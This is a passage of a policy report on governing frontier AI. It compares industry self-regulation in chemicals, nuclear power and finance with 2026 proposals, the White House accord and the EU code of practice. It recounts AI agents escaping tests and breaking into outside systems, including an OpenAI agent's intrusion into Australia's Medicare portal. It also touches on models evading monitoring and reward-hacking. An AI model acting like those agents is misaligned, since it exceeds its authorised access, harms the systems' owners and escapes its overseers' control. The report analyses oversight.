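These powers did not prevent some enormous frauds. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in December 2008. FINRA could argue that it had no authority over the advisory business at the centre of the fraud. It had less of an excuse with Allen Stanford, who sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that it had failed to follow up properly on several warnings about the certificates. The SEC also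 missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated complaints, so public regulation does not guarantee that fraud will be caught either.

The SEC fared even worse when it relied on the largest investment banks to assess their own risks, under a voluntary programme it began in 2004. In 2008, after Bear Stearns failed, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### What separated the better results from the worse

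| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The trade association | INPO, with advice from the industry | FINRA, with SEC approval |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | INPO's teams, alongside the NRC | FINRA's examiners, under the SEC |
| Main sanctions | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, reports to the NRC | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
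| Can a company stay out? | Yes | In theory, but it might lose its insurance | Rarely, if it deals with the public |
| Who can stop dangerous conduct | Nobody within the programme | The NRC | FINRA and the SEC |

INPO and FINRA had inspectors, costly sanctions and the backing of a public regulator, while Responsible Care had none of these. King later drew similar lessons in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, finding that the more effective programmes used outside pressure to discipline members, checked compliance impartially and had a forum for revising the rules.

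Self-regulation also works better when members suffer from each other's failures, but this was not enough for the chemical companies. King and Lenox suggest the companies joined forces to protect their reputation, which a trade association can improve through publicity as well as through cleaner plants. The oil spill commission thought pressure from fellow executives had made Responsible Care work, but the pollution figures give little support to that view.

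The commission treated self-policing as a supplement to government regulation. It cited the American power companies that fought off rules on coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The commission also warned oil companies not to put their lobbying group in charge of a safety body, because the public would not believe the body.

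Three industries are too few to establish which condition matters most, and nuclear power had other advantages. It had few companies, and King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between them. A plant owner could therefore reveal its weaknesses without losing customers to a rival. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely and guard their methods. Unless a government gives their industry body legal backing, competition law may prevent them from punishing each other, as it limited the chemical association.

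### Neighbours, workers and customers

Responsible Care was supposed to involve local communities in decisions, according to the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*. But executives ran the American association and each company set its own targets, so residents who met with a plant's managers could not make them set a stricter limit.

People living near a nuclear plant were not allowed to know the grade INPO gave it. After Pate's letter became public, Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, asked the NRC to hold formal hearings before Peach Bottom reopened. In his letter for the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988), he argued that only hearings would let the state and citizens' groups obtain the company's documents and question its staff under oath. The NRC declined to hold a general hearing on the plant's problems and took comments at public meetings instead. It left a separate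 panel to decide whether the state could contest some narrow changes to the plant's licence.

Workers took part in INPO's inspections as technical experts, but its board consisted of senior executives. According to Casey's letter, Peach Bottom had fired an employee for raising safety concerns. The General Electric engineers got results only by going to the regulator. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could not do this in the same way, because no American agency licensed OpenAI's models.

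Customers of the brokers FINRA regulates have more formal opportunities to be heard. They can comment on FINRA's proposed rules through the SEC and take disputes with brokers to arbitration, although FINRA also runs the arbitration service. They have no vote on who fills the 12 public seats on FINRA's board.

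## The 2026 White House accord and the industry's planned standards body

Chemical companies set up a joint safety programme after the Bhopal disaster, and nuclear plant owners did the same after the Three Mile Island accident. AI developers started planning theirs in the summer of 2026, when the US government had just forced Anthropic to shut off its newest models and the companies were finding out that their own agents had broken into other people's computers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision.

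### An agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered outside systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta had also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

An incident in Australia is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has a website where researchers can look up health statistics. In June, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

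Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses the documents to reconstruct the breach. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, in the early hours of 19 June Australian time, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

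The government did not hear about the breach for 84 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 30 days to report it, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed a Services Australia mailbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

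Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But Australia learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI searched its own records. A law requiring companies to report a breach as soon as they discover it would have shortened the 84-day delay by at most 30 days. Better monitoring during the test could have eliminated the rest of the delay or stopped the agent.

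### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. He told Axios that the government's improvised action against Anthropic in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

In Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the process works roughly like this:

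1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and sets a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer voluntarily gives the body access to the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, looking for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safety controls, and signs of deception.
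4. After release, the developer and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that come to light.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making the model safer. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter at first. He would also encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and fund safety research. He thought the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

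The executive order of 2 June also sets a 30-day limit, though an earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Thirty days is enough for many automated tests, but not for the laboratory studies that Anthropic has found it needs to judge the risk from biological weapons. The standards body would have to start those studies on an earlier version of the model or accept weaker evidence.

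The industry would provide most of the money so that the body could afford expert staff and large amounts of computing power. Axios reports that Hassabis wanted a majority of the board to be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. They would sit alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three specialists for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that an independent majority is enough. It compares the funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose investments they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but allow only money from neutral sources to fund the work of defining what counts as safe. This would remove the most direct conflict of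 interest if a government or foundation was willing to fund that work.

They raise a second difficulty that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. It would have to publish enough for outsiders to judge its work without releasing details that might show attackers how to misuse a model.

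### Who would be exempt, and when testing would become compulsory

Models below the threshold would be exempt, including most models from start-ups and universities. The rules would apply to models above it, whether open or closed, from any country. Hassabis expected companies to want the frontier label for its prestige.

Prestige may attract a company that sells to cautious corporate customers, but it is less likely to persuade a Chinese developer to give an American institution an unreleased model. TechCentral, a South African technology site, points out that Hassabis did not explain how the body would compel developers such as DeepSeek or Zhipu to take part. Once testing became compulsory, the requirement could keep these developers out of the US market, but it could not stop people elsewhere from downloading their models' weights.

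The compulsory stage would turn a voluntary testing service into something close to a licensing agency. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough, or whether a developer that failed could appeal. The June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, so the change would probably need an act of Congress. Amodei wanted a federal agency that had the power, from the start, to block unsafe models.

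The plan would have done little to protect the Australians. The breach happened while OpenAI was testing its agent internally, so a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it. A review after the breach might have shown that the model tended to work around restrictions, which would have protected the public after release but not the organisations the model had already entered.

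### The companies go ahead without the government

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal within a day, though Musk called it only a good starting point. The White House was already considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Progress then slowed. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August to clear up confusion about the federal rules, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rulebook stayed secret.

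By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by *The Information* that the companies had first wanted federal supervision but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

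The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies have not announced what it could do to a member that broke the rules. OpenAI publicly confirmed the joint work, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

The federal government still had CAISI's voluntary testing agreements and the export powers it had used in June, but neither was connected to the authority. Unlike FINRA, the authority would have no federal agency behind it. In this respect it would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, although certified auditors would improve on that programme's original self-assessment.

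### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence five days after *The Information*'s report: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. Huang's signature was a little surprising, because earlier that month he had called warnings about AI "irresponsible".

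The accord is two pages long. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
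3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

These controls apply while a company is still training a model, so they fit the summer's incidents better than a test before release does. If the first layer had worked at OpenAI in June, someone would have noticed the Medicare breach well before August.

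The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Zuckerberg describing the agreement as a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

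### Dates, but no date for the audits

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the signatories agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

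The last commitment is softer. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Given the order of the dates, a company could hire its auditor on 31 December, then adopt its minimum standards and hold the committee meeting on 31 January, so the directors would be reviewing standards that no auditor had had time to test.

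The auditor's access also matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of what a developer may allow. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. A company could meet the accord's deadline with an auditor that had much weaker rights.

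The three arrangements give different answers to the five questions about who governs a release:

| | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | The authority that the three companies are setting up | Each company sets its own controls; the signatories discuss common standards |
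| Who checks? | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside auditors certified by the authority | An internal team and an external auditor hired by the company |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody outside the company at first; later, a failed test would block it in the US | Not announced | Nobody outside the company |
| Who has a voice? | Independent experts, industry, government and open-source representatives | Not announced | The signatories and the White House |
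| Who can appeal? | Not specified | Not announced | No procedure |

### What happens if a company breaks its word?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for the accord as it stands. The companies made their promises in public, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against a company that broke them. Companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and they can change their methods as the technology changes. An auditor may find a faulty process before it hurts anyone. If an accident happens, the audit will help a court tell recklessness from a risk nobody had understood.

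This is an advantage over the 2023 commitments, which had no independent check on whether a company's controls worked. It is also faster than creating a federal agency, which would need a law, a budget and staff. The companies expect to have auditors three months after signing.

The FTC can act most easily on a specific promise. It could challenge a company that falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, but it would find it much harder to show that a company's controls were not "robust", a word the accord does not define. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with AI misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. The omission does not prevent the FTC from acting, but it suggests that enforcing the accord may not be a priority.

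Cato worries about what the government might do, because the accord lists the companies' duties but puts no limits on official powers. Developers do not know whether a good audit protects them from legal action, or whether officials could respond to a bad one with the kind of export order they used against Anthropic. The accord also does not cover a new company that reaches the frontier and declines to sign. Courts might eventually treat the accord's four layers as normal good practice and expect everyone to follow them, but that would take years of litigation.

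Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, thinks reducing the risks requires strong legal liability and regulation, as well as a change in the race between developers. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company.

### Agreed limits on capability

None of these arrangements limits how powerful a model a developer may train. In their July statement, the employees asked the government to help build tools for a slowdown, but they set no limit either. In November, OpenAI suggested a way for companies to agree on limits among themselves.

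On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers set limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the first test would be whether people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing. They argued that even a system that shared human values might escape human control if nobody could understand it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their pledge that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

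OpenAI had acted alone in September, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company described a "real competitive cost" and complained that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. With a common limit, each company could hold back without assuming it would lose customers to the others.

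Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman's essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that broke it. The essay also gave governments no specific role. Amodei, who had published his own plan a few hours earlier, wanted legislation to handle these matters.

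### Measuring how capable a model is

A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman adopted the idea, to be used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of p₁ for the first word, p₂ for the second, and so on for N words. Then

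log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. This seemingly small gain coincided with the models' progress from fluent conversation to major advances in mathematics and hacking.

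He argues that training a model to predict text creates its underlying ability, and later techniques mainly draw that ability out. Ordinary benchmarks also stop being useful once models score close to 100% on them, while perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would restrain a model's potential before its developer discovered what it could do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and agreed that AI should not improve itself without human oversight. But perplexity depends only on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and not on the second, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks.

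IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers Kaplan used to show how much this matters. He compared the log-perplexity of four OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of capability:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

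If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, they would have had to stop at GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was much more capable. Three of Anthropic's models had almost identical perplexities, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A developer under pressure to stay within the limit could find ways to make the number look worse without making the model weaker. It might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat to raise its score if the rewards are badly designed.

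Comparisons between companies are difficult too. Developers divide text into tokens differently and test their models on different documents, so equally good models can get different scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem. An independent tester could reduce the problem by measuring every model on the same secret texts and adjusting for token length, but OpenAI currently calculates its figures with its own internal code.

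thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts these criticisms and still finds the measure highly useful. It probably tracks progress better than the amount of computation used in training, because developers keep learning to get more from the same computation. Kaplan's figures support this point. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less.

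Kaplan suggests testing finished models on a broad capability index and checking directly whether they can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI is speeding up research, place outside auditors inside companies, and make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. Altman and Brockman had already said that perplexity should not be the only measure, so the two companies are closer to agreement than the exchange might suggest. They still need to agree on a number and on who will check it.

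### Is it a cartel?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but complained about who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect.

Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. A standards body that certifies auditors could require checks that cost a small company a much larger share of its income than they cost Google. Cato, which likes the accord, also complains that smaller developers have no say while the large ones shape their own future rules.

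Models below Hassabis's threshold would not have to be tested, which answers part of the objection. Any company that builds a frontier model could also join on the same terms. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would strongly influence where the threshold is set, and a rival that later crossed it would join after the rules were written. The three companies could weaken the objection by giving smaller developers seats on the board before the authority adopts its first standards.

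Agreed limits on capability are a harder case. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint decision to delay a better model closely resembles such an agreement. Adopting the limit separately, as Pachocki suggested, might lower the companies' legal risk, but a court could still infer an agreement from their identical decisions. The companies may therefore want an exemption. That would go against Lina Khan's advice to enforce existing laws, because it would free the largest developers from one of those laws just as they began to coordinate.

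### Toy example 5: a delay that suits the companies

Suppose three developers are racing to launch similar models. Each will spend 10 on a rushed launch that mostly takes customers from the other two. If all three agree to wait three months, they save a total of 30, while users lose 40 because they get the models later.

If the companies spend the three months on safety, the expected harm falls from 80 to 30, a gain of 50, and the agreement leaves society better off by 40 (30 − 40 + 50 = 40). If they do little with the time, the expected harm falls only to 75, and the agreement leaves society worse off by 5 (30 − 40 + 5 = −5).

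The companies save 30 in both cases, so they would be willing to sign either way, and their enthusiasm for a delay is no evidence that it makes anyone safer. A sensible exemption could cover only delays for which an independent reviewer had checked the safety work, and it could expire unless Congress renewed it. It should also leave price-fixing illegal, since nobody needs to discuss prices to monitor a model.

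### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. His proposal lets developers set the thresholds. They know more than anyone about how to measure a model, but how much risk other people should accept is not a technical question, and engineers' answers to it deserve no more weight than anyone else's.

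Better experts on the board would not solve this. The specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations predict that the public will distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines AI's effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. They also expect allied governments to hesitate to let an American, industry-funded body judge international standards. TechCentral makes the same complaint for Africa, whose governments would have no say in a body that decided which models reached their markets.

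Defenders could answer that a narrow body is more likely to work. A panel of experts can find out within a month whether a model helps people make a weapon, whereas governments have argued about jobs and inequality for centuries. Their argument is a good reason to begin with a few severe dangers. Hassabis thinks that the wider questions should not be left to technologists, and he hoped that an American body would lead to shared international standards, but other countries would be relying on Washington and the companies to involve others later.

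Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body would achieve much even within its own remit. He points to international financial standards, which worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced consequences. He considers a standard without penalties "only a suggestion".

Australia's task force is considering whether OpenAI's agent broke the law. The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, without waiting for the companies to agree on their own rules.

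## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has the kind of law that Australia is planning. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts published in July 2025 after consulting companies, campaigners and academics. The code is the main working example of co-regulation for frontier AI. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares it with the industry codes under EU data protection law, but finds that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has a more substantial role in the AI code.

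### From legal duty to working steps

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

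The code's safety chapter turns these extra duties into a procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
2. It lists the model's risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
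3. It tests the model and brings in independent evaluators. It can skip the outsiders if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.
5. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The full report can arrive up to 15 working days late if the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and has received a shorter version.
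6. After release, it monitors the model and gives outside evaluators free access. It normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 working days.

The developer still sets its own risk levels and makes the decision in step 4. The AI Office receives the developer's reasons, but the developer can launch without the Office's approval of them. The main gain over a company's voluntary safety framework is that a public authority sees the full argument and can challenge it.

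The code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A five-day limit would have cut OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach by 25 days, but the period begins only when a company learns that its model was involved. The code also requires developers to notify the authorities, but not the victim.

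### A thousand participants

The AI Office first planned to draft the code in private, but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It then appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine people who wrote the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Markus Anderljung, who had earlier joined Schuett and colleagues in arguing for broad legal principles under close public oversight.

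Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists them as model developers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, copyright holders, campaign groups and academics. The experts published drafts in November, December and March 2025, and participants had about two weeks to comment in writing on each one. The first draft received 354 submissions.

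MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting, while everyone else used online forms. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) says the speed of the process and the technical knowledge it demanded were barriers. A small charity would have struggled to study a long technical draft in two weeks, whereas a large developer could assign a team to it.

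### Separate meetings for developers

Developers also met the experts in separate workshops. The first took place in October 2024, before there was a draft. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Everyone else in the process received only high-level minutes.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta had told officials in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach".

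In June, Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati made a more serious complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest text only to them. The other participants had last seen a published draft in March, and the final version came out on 10 July.

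Before these complaints, the Commission had explained that it held the workshops because developers were the code's "main addressees", and had said that the minutes would keep the discussions transparent. In March the experts also planned to invite campaign groups and companies that build on the models to further discussions. ASIS International reports that when the final version appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act itself gives developers the leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one.

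This is a fair defence of the workshops, because the people who have to carry out a test know whether it is practical. But it is a weak reason for showing a late draft to only a few companies, since campaigners could also have read it and objected to any change that weakened it.

### How discrimination moved through the drafts

The treatment of discrimination shows what outsiders could and could not change.

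| Version | Where discrimination stood | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Last in the list of systemic risks | Campaigners wanted it taken more seriously |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of optional risks | Campaigners and members of the European Parliament protested |
| Final code, July 2025 | Outside the four compulsory risks, but developers must consider it when they look for others | Both sides could claim something |

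The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected to the first draft. CDT (2024) argued that research had already documented bias in general-purpose models, while the evidence for some of the risks ranked above it was weaker. The third draft moved away from what CDT had argued for. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributed this to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk counts as systemic only if the most advanced capabilities cause it.

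The drafters had a different explanation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They thought other companies that use a model should answer for uses that infringe people's rights, because its developer cannot know everything those companies will do with it. Campaign groups rejected this in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), which cites an international scientific report that treats bias and privacy violations as established harms of the models themselves. Members of the European Parliament who had helped write the Act called the narrowing of its rules "dangerous, undemocratic", according to ANSA (2025).

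The final text restored some of what campaigners had lost in the March draft. Brando Benifei, one of those members, told IAPP that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, and that developers had "obtained important concessions" too. The order of events suggests that the protests contributed to the changes, although it does not prove that any one letter did. Publishing the drafts also helped, because campaigners could see what they had lost.

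### Toy example 6: a biased hiring tool

Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign names. The final code requires the developer to consider discrimination when it lists risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if, among other conditions, it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The developer's older models have the same bias, so it decides that the risk is not systemic and stops analysing it. It must describe how it identified risks in its report to the AI Office, which may disagree. If the model had instead shown some skill with biological weapons, the developer would have had to continue the analysis.

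If a company in Lyon builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model and the tool rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant cannot use the AI Office's public complaints system against the model's developer. That system excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The company can complain through a separate channel for businesses that build on someone else's model, but it may not want to reveal that its product is biased. The developer's staff can report a breach anonymously.

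The drafters expected companies like the one in Lyon to take responsibility for such harms. But the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring, until 2 December 2027. Until then the applicant has to rely on older laws against discrimination.

### Who signed, and what refusal means

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

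Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it meets the Act's requirements in another way, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so signatories have less to prove. Nemitz and Oueslati expect demonstrating compliance without the code to take a lot of work, and think American judges might treat a refusal to follow it as evidence of negligence.

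A developer that rejects the European code is still bound by the law, whereas one that left the review board Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 would have escaped all of its rules. Companies nevertheless had some leverage during the drafting because, as Nemitz and Oueslati complain, some in the EU judged the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

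The code is also a temporary measure until formal European standards are ready, which Farrell and Emborg (2024), in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, expect to happen in August 2027 or later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections, restrict a model's access to the European market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Postponing the high-risk rules did not delay these powers. Enforcement for older models does not start until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

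The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

The office then faced a harder case, the summer's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission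 was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. That may be more than the Act requires, and the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Act, like a test just before release, does not cover risks that arise earlier, while a model is being developed.

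Staffing is another constraint. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July, while the experts who wrote the safety chapter had recommended 100. Those experts had also assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the chapter, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff across the office, subject to the 2027 budget.

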